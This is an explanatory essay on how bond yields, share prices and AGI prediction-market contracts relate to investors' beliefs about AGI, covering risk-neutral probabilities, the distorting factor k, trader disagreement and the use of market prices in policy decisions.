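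Comparing ordinary and inflation-linked bonds is a simple way to check whether extreme outcomes could be the whole explanation. Suppose the chance that money will be useless in ten years falls from 10% to 5%. The price of every bond that pays in ten years should then rise by the same 5.6%, so the ratio of ordinary to inflation-linked bond prices should stay the same. But this ratio rose around the releases for bonds of about nine years or longer, so something else must also have changed.

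However, the test doesn't rule out extreme outcomes as the cause of lower real yields. A lower chance of extinction could explain the entire rise in inflation-linked bond prices, while lower expected inflation could explain why ordinary bond prices rose more.

Andrews and Farboodi measured the possible changes in belief using interest rates for periods starting ten years in the future. These rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release, compared with other dates. Growing uncertainty about the long-run growth rate would have lowered rates more for more distant periods, but there was no clear sign of that. With a γ of 2, the fall in rates means that expected annual growth fell by 0.049 percentage points, that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.098 percentage points, or some combination of the two.

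Over 30 releases, the changes would add up to a fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected yearly growth, or of 2.93 points in the yearly probability of extinction or unlimited abundance. For this to be true, investors must have either become much more pessimistic about growth during a period of rapid AI progress, or started out believing there was at least a 26% chance per decade of one of those two outcomes. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these numbers are surprisingly large and that the model's assumptions are implausible.

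### Explanations that allow for faster growth

Caleb Maresca argues in a 2026 paper that yields can also fall when investors expect AI to speed up growth, if the people who buy bonds don't share in the gains. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AGI in his model raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, while the riskless interest rate falls to near zero and the equity premium rises from 6% to over 20%. At 11% growth, the Ramsey rule with a ρ of 1% and a γ of 1 would put the riskless rate at 12%.

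As Andrews and Farboodi explain it, AI in this model shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. People who depend on their wages and hold safe bonds may consume less, even though total consumption rises. For these bondholders k is above 1, and they set the price of bonds.

Chow and his colleagues anticipated part of this objection in their essay. They argued that asset prices roughly reflect the average investor weighted by wealth, so if only a small elite became rich, its reluctance to save would still dominate. That would be true if the elite could borrow freely. If the interest rate were near zero, people who expected huge gains from AGI would borrow to spend more now or to buy shares, which would push the rate back up. Maresca's result therefore requires something to limit or discourage this borrowing, such as credit limits or the risk of owning shares.

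Maresca had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025). In that paper's model, income shifts from workers to whoever controls the AI systems, and households with more wealth when AI arrives control more of them. Households therefore compete to build wealth before then, which raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. According to Blockworks, a financial news site, the later paper says that the two "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

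Andrews and Farboodi discuss two more explanations for falling yields. Ricardo Caballero suggests that the gains from AI go mainly to wealthy people, who save a larger fraction of their money. Their savings push interest rates down, even if most people expect to consume more. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that faster growth would make it easier for the US government to repay its debts, so investors would accept a lower yield on its bonds. If that were the main reason, the cost of insurance against a US default should also have fallen around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of five-year insurance, although five-year yields did fall.

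A finding by Daniel Björkegren could help to choose between these explanations. Building on an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, he found that yields fell around the release of *closed-weight* models, which only the developer can run, but rose around the release of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. Perhaps investors expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, making bond buyers richer too. But open models could also affect investors' beliefs about extinction or the profits of leading companies. Andrews and Farboodi's main sample contains only releases by companies whose flagship models are closed. When they added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose flagship models were open, their results became statistically weaker.

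### Opposite beliefs behind the same yield

Long-term real yields have risen since Chow and his colleagues wrote their essay. The 30-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and Wachter and Wachter used a long-term riskless rate of 2.7% after inflation in 2026. In Chow and his colleagues' model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would raise the yield by the same 1.1 points. But the model also predicts a yield of 2.8% if transformative AI is impossible, so judging by the yield's level rather than its rise, investors don't expect it at all.

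Factors other than AI have also affected yields. Real rates rose by about two points during 2022, and Chow and his colleagues thought high inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were a much more plausible cause than AI. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations hadn't shown up in interest rates.

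The formula at the start of this section shows that many different beliefs are consistent with a 30-year real yield of 2.7%. Here p is the chance that AGI arrives within 30 years.

| Yield if AGI were impossible | k | Real-world probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 0 | 28% |
| 1.6% | 0.25 | 37% |
| 2.7% | 1 | Any |
| 2.7% | Any value except 1 | 0% |
| 3.8% | 1.5 | 75% |
| 3.8% | 3.16 | 17% |

Investors may also think AGI could make them richer or poorer. Suppose they have a γ of 4 and see a 23% chance that AGI doubles their consumption and a 10% chance that it cuts their consumption by a quarter. The two effects on the bond's price almost cancel, so these investors, who put the chance of AGI at 33%, would pay almost the same for the bond as investors who thought AGI was impossible.

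## When is a market-implied probability of AGI still useful?

Some uses of a market price don't require knowing k. A pension fund that wants to insure against AGI, for example, needs to know what the insurance costs, and can ignore how likely other investors think AGI is. Other uses require only a limit on k, or confidence that it hasn't changed.

### Whether investors think AGI is possible

If people pay for a claim on AGI, some of them must think it might pay out, or hope to resell it to someone who does. We learn little from this alone, because even a one-in-a-million chance would give the claim a price.

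A limit on k makes the inference stronger. Suppose no investor who helps set the price has a γ above 4 or expects AGI to cut her consumption by more than a third. Then k is at most about 5.1, and a q* of 20% implies a belief of at least 4.7%. Someone who thinks that limit is too low can use a higher one, which lowers the minimum belief.

A low price doesn't imply a low probability, since a claim on human extinction or extreme abundance can be worthless even if the outcome is likely. Nobody trades claims on most outcomes involving AGI, and the lack of a price isn't evidence that an outcome is likely or unlikely.

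### How beliefs change

The risk-neutral odds are k times the real-world odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

ln[q* / (1 − q*)] = ln[p / (1 − p)] + ln k

If k is the same on two dates, it drops out when we subtract one date's equation from the other's. The real-world odds must then have changed by the same factor as the risk-neutral odds.

Suppose q* rises from 10% to 20%. The risk-neutral odds rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and investors' own odds rise by the same factor. If k is 0.25, their belief has risen from 31% to 50%. If k is 3.16, it has risen from 3.4% to 7.3%. Without knowing k, we know the factor but not whether the belief rose by 19 percentage points or by four.

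The factor also measures how strong investors think the evidence is. By Bayes' rule, news multiplies investors' odds by 2.25 if they think it was 2.25 times as likely to appear in a world where AGI is coming by that date as in one where it isn't. An observer can therefore learn how strongly investors treated a new AI model as evidence for AGI by that date without knowing what they believed before its release.

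Unfortunately, news about AI in particular could change k. The next table starts from investors with a γ of 2 who put the chance of AGI at 31% and expect it to double their consumption, which gives a q* of 10%.

| What investors learn | New belief | Consumption with AGI, relative to no AGI | New k | New q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is more likely | 50% | 2 times | 0.25 | 20% |
| They would gain less from AGI | 31% | 1.33 times | 0.56 | 20% |
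| AGI is more likely and they would gain more | 50% | 3 times | 0.11 | 10% |

The price doubles in the second row even though the probability people assign to AGI hasn't changed, and it doesn't move in the third row when that probability rises sharply. The fall in bond yields around model releases is ambiguous for the same reason.

Large price changes are more informative than small ones. If we know that k at most doubled, a rise in q* from 10% to 20% shows that investors now think AGI is more likely. But a rise from 10% to 12% could happen just because investors now expect AGI to increase their consumption by 81% instead of 100%.

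With shares, news can change the payoffs as well. The chip maker's share in the opening example was worth $86.80, based on a payoff of $300 with AGI and $80 without. If investors decide that the AGI payoff will be $400, the share rises to $100.80. Someone who still assumed $300 would calculate that q* had risen from 20% to 29%, even though it was still 20%.

The price of a claim with a deadline also changes as time passes. If investors see a 20% chance of AGI within ten years, spread evenly, then after five years without AGI they should see only an 11% chance in the remaining five. A falling price might therefore mean only that the deadline is closer.

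Even in very large markets, prices can move a long way for reasons unrelated to beliefs. *Optimal Policy and Market-Based Expectations* (Bauer and Rudebusch, 2015) discusses the gap between yields on ordinary and inflation-linked US government bonds, which many people use to measure expected inflation. In the autumn of 2011, the measure for inflation five to ten years ahead suddenly fell by more than a percentage point, although actual inflation had risen and surveys showed steady long-term expectations. Bauer and Rudebusch attribute much of the fall to the European debt crisis, which led frightened investors to buy ordinary US bonds but not the inflation-linked ones, which are harder to sell. Without the surveys, observers could easily have mistaken the fall for a change in expectations. Regular surveys of investors about AGI would provide a similar check.

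### Contracts that pay out on AGI

A contract that pays a dollar if AGI arrives avoids the problem of changing payoffs. Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts on future events, offers something close to this, and Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet, also lists Kalshi's contracts. In June 2026, Solflare's listing *When will any company achieve AGI?* showed prices of 64% for AGI before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. A price of 73% means a contract paying a dollar costs about 73 cents.

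These contracts pay if a company officially and explicitly announces that it has achieved AGI, so "near-AGI" or "AGI-level" doesn't count. Because the payout depends on the statement, a company might make it early to attract investors, or avoid the word to escape regulation. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* listed a narrower contract in April 2026, at 44% for an announcement by OpenAI before 2030. Some of the gap between 44% and 71% may come from news in the two months between the listings. The rest reflects the chance that another company makes the announcement and OpenAI doesn't, which has little to do with when the technology will arrive.

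The contract's definition of AGI also affects k. If a company could announce AGI without much changing in the economy, traders would be about as rich after the announcement as without it. k would then be close to 1, and the price would be a fairly direct guide to how likely traders think an announcement is. A contract with a stricter definition, such as one that required AI to do most jobs, would be closer to what people want to know, but its k could be far from 1.

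The time value of money also complicates the price. In the opening example, claims on AGI and no AGI together cost 70 cents, the same as a riskless bond. On a prediction market, the two sides together put up a full dollar. Suppose the exchange pays no interest on that dollar and traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere. At that rate, a dollar paid at the start of 2031 was worth about 84 cents in June 2026. Buying at 73 cents and holding the contract to the end makes sense for a trader only if she puts the chance of an announcement at 87% or more, even if her k is 1. Taking the other side for 27 cents makes sense only if she puts it at 68% or less. Anyone in between has reason to stay out of the market, so the price of 73 cents might not match any trader's belief.

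The effect is greater for distant dates. With a ten-year contract and bonds at 70 cents, someone who was certain that AGI was impossible wouldn't bet against it unless the price was above 30 cents, because at any lower price she would make more money from a bond. A few enthusiasts could therefore keep the price at 20 cents even if nearly everyone else thought AGI had no chance.

Because of fees, a trader's beliefs must differ more from the market price before a trade is worthwhile. A one-cent fee adds little to the cost of a 73-cent contract but raises the cost of a two-cent contract by half. When few people trade, a single order can also move the price, and the latest price may be out of date. Thin trading is less of a problem for popular short-term contracts. The Information, a technology news site, reported that bets on one new OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million.

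The same article mentions Manifold, a site that uses play money, where traders thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. Play money can't buy anything, so it wouldn't become less useful to traders if AGI made them rich. That removes most of the problem with k, but it also gives traders less reason to be careful. For American football games, at least, real-money and play-money markets were about equally accurate in one comparison.

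### What the price means when traders disagree

Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed that the price of such a contract need not equal the average of what traders think, though people often call it "the market's belief".

Manski's traders care only about their average winnings, and each has a fixed budget that is unrelated to her beliefs. If she thinks AGI is more likely than the price suggests, she spends her whole budget on the AGI contract. Otherwise she spends it all on the opposite contract. At a price of 20 cents, $100 buys 500 AGI contracts or 125 of the opposite ones, which cost 80 cents each. The exchange creates the two contracts in pairs, so traders must hold equal numbers of each, and this requires four sceptics for every believer. A price of 20 cents therefore means that 20% of traders put the chance of AGI above 20%. In general, if π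 is the price,

π = fraction of traders whose belief is above π

A price of 20 cents is compatible with a wide range of average beliefs. Suppose 20% of traders are believers and the rest are sceptics. If the sceptics all think AGI is impossible and the believers put its probability just above 20%, the average belief is about 4%. If the sceptics put it just below 20% and the believers are certain of AGI, the average is about 36%. Manski shows that the average can be anywhere between π² and 2π − π², where π is the price in dollars. At a price of 50 cents, the range is 25% to 75%.

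Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that real traders don't bet everything they have on a small difference of opinion. If traders have logarithmic utility, or a γ of 1, each one buys

wealth × (belief − π) / [π(1 − π)]

contracts, where a negative number means a bet against the event. The number is proportional to the gap between her belief and the price. When beliefs are unrelated to wealth, the bets on the two sides balance only if the price equals the average belief. If richer traders have different beliefs from poorer ones, the price equals the average weighted by wealth.

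For example, a trader with $1,000 who thinks AGI has a 30% chance will buy 625 contracts at 20 cents. She will have $1,500 if AGI arrives and $875 if it doesn't, so a dollar is worth 0.58 times as much to her with AGI as without, which makes her k 0.58. Multiplying her odds of 3 to 7 by 0.58 gives 1 to 4, which matches the price. An equally rich trader who thinks the chance is 10% takes the other side and will have $500 if AGI arrives and $1,125 if it doesn't. This makes her k 2.25, so her odds of 1 to 9 also become 1 to 4. Each trader bets until her possible gains and losses have changed her k enough to make her content with the price, even though neither believes the chance is 20%.

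He and Treich (2017) prove in *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs* that only logarithmic utility makes the price equal the average belief for every possible set of beliefs. Wolfers and Zitzewitz argue that the difference is usually small even with other utility functions. They compared prices with about 1.4 million forecasts of American football games from a contest that rewarded honest probabilities, and found that prices stayed close to the average forecast. Manski's model did not fit these data well.

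Beliefs about AGI may be much more divided than beliefs about football. Suppose that half of the traders put the chance of AGI at 2% and the other half at 60%, that they are equally rich, and that AGI wouldn't affect them except through their bets. Their average belief is 31%, but the price depends on their attitude to risk:

| Traders' attitude to risk | Price of the AGI contract |
|---|---|
| They care only about average winnings and bet everything | 50 cents |
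| γ = 1 | 31 cents |
| γ = 2 | 24 cents |
| γ = 4 | 20 cents |

*Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* (Gjerstad, 2004) explains the direction of the error. If beliefs are spread symmetrically around their average, a γ above 1 pushes the price away from 50 cents. The paper also finds that the error is small for typical levels of risk aversion when most beliefs cluster around one value, but the beliefs in the table form two separate groups.

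A bigger difficulty for AGI is that Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume the event affects traders only through their bets, which is nearly true of a football game. In He and Treich's model, traders have logarithmic utility and equal wealth, and they also gain or lose a certain amount if the event happens. If AGI would double their wealth and their average belief is 50%, the price is 33 cents. If it would cost them a quarter of their wealth, the price is 57 cents. The formula with k gives the same prices when everyone agrees that the chance is 50%. Keeping the bets small doesn't help, because even a one-dollar prize is worth less to someone AGI has made rich.

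He and Treich add that the price would equal the average belief again if these outside gains and losses averaged zero and were unrelated to beliefs. That seems unlikely for AGI, since people who expect it soon have more reason to own AI shares.

Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) dismissed Manski's paper as "something of a red herring". It argued that supporters of prediction markets claim only that prices are good forecasts, perhaps the best available, and that Manski offered no better way to combine what people know. This defence is strong for elections, where researchers can compare many prices with results, but there is no such record for AGI. Traders who rely on the same public evidence may also make the same mistakes, which averaging doesn't remove.

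Manski preferred to ask people directly for their probabilities and perhaps reward them for accuracy. A survey would also show how much people disagree, which a price can't. But rewards for accuracy would bring back part of the problem with k, since a person paid in 2036 would care how useful the money would be then.

### Using risk-neutral probabilities to make decisions

For some decisions, the effect of k on the price is an advantage. In *Optimal Outlooks* (2012), Kocherlakota, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, argued that policymakers should weigh future costs and benefits by risk-neutral probabilities instead of statistical forecasts, because risk-neutral probabilities already give more weight to outcomes in which money is more useful. His example was a regulator deciding whether to let large banks pay dividends. The money would be most useful in a financial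 crisis, so the regulator should give a crisis more weight than its probability alone would justify.

The same argument applies to AGI. Suppose a government can spend $100 million on a programme that will provide benefits worth $900 million in 2036 if AGI has arrived, and nothing otherwise. If the AGI claim trades at 14 cents, the benefits are worth $126 million today, so the programme is worthwhile. That holds whether investors put the chance of AGI at 50% and expect to be rich, or at 7% and expect to be poor. A government that multiplied the benefits by 7% and discounted them at the riskless rate would value them at about $44 million and reject a programme that people would pay for.

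Feldman, Heinecke, Kocherlakota and colleagues showed that if markets are complete, this method leads to the same outcome as maximising a representative household's expected wellbeing. Bauer and Rudebusch object that real markets aren't complete and that many households don't take part in them. The people who set prices may also be foreigners, whose welfare isn't the policymaker's responsibility.

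This objection is especially serious for AGI because shareholders and workers may have very different values of k. Suppose the programme instead costs $100 million and gives displaced workers $300 million if AGI arrives. At market prices, the benefits are worth $42 million. If investors believe the chance of AGI is 50% and have a k of 0.25, workers who share that belief and have a k of 3.16 would value the benefits at about $160 million. If investors instead believe the chance is 20% and have a k of 1, the same workers, sharing that belief, would value the benefits at about $93 million, which is less than the cost. (Both figures assume that workers value a guaranteed dollar in 2036 at 70 cents.) Both cases are consistent with the same market prices, so the government needs to know p to decide whether the programme is worth its cost.

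*On the Use of Market-Based Probabilities for Policy Decisions* (Armenter, 2015) shows that prices can mislead even when markets are complete and everyone is alike. In one example, there is a 5% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin people if there were no dam but make them rich if a dam let them use the water to irrigate valuable crops. If people expect the government not to build the dam, the risk-neutral probability of heavy rain is about 21%, and the dam looks well worth its cost. If they expect the government to build it, that probability is about 2%, and the dam looks like a waste of money. Building it is the right choice in both cases. Similarly, if investors expected the government to protect everyone who would lose from AGI, the price of an AGI claim would be low, and someone who looked only at the price might conclude that nobody needed protection.

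Market prices are also the wrong weights for benefits that aren't money, because they partly reflect how useful an extra dollar would be in each state, which has no bearing on how many people live. Suppose a government can afford only one of two safety programmes. The first would save 1,000 lives if AGI arrives, and the second would save 200 lives if it doesn't. With a q* of 20%, the first appears to save more lives on average, 200 compared with 160. But if the real-world probability is 7%, the first would save about 70 on average and the second about 185. Armenter nevertheless thinks that prices mislead policymakers only in a minority of cases, and that they can improve a decision even when they don't settle it.

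Kocherlakota's argument works best for a hedge, where the benefit is money and someone trades the claim. A pension fund that will owe an extra $1 billion in 2036 if AGI has arrived can cover the whole risk by buying a billion AGI claims for $140 million. Its managers' own beliefs don't affect that cost. If they set aside only $50 million because they thought AGI had a 7% chance, the fund would be short of money if AGI arrived.

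Forecasting when AGI will arrive is different, because k can distort the timing as well as the total probability. Suppose investors see a 25% chance that AGI arrives in the next five years, a 25% chance that it arrives in the following five, and a 50% chance that it takes longer. Compared with no AGI by then, they expect to consume three times as much in ten years if AGI arrives in the first period, and one and a half times as much if it arrives in the second. With a γ of 2, the risk-neutral probabilities for claims that pay at the end of the ten years are about 4%, 17% and 78%. A forecaster who read these as beliefs would think that investors considered arrival in the second period four times as likely as in the first, although they consider the two equally likely.
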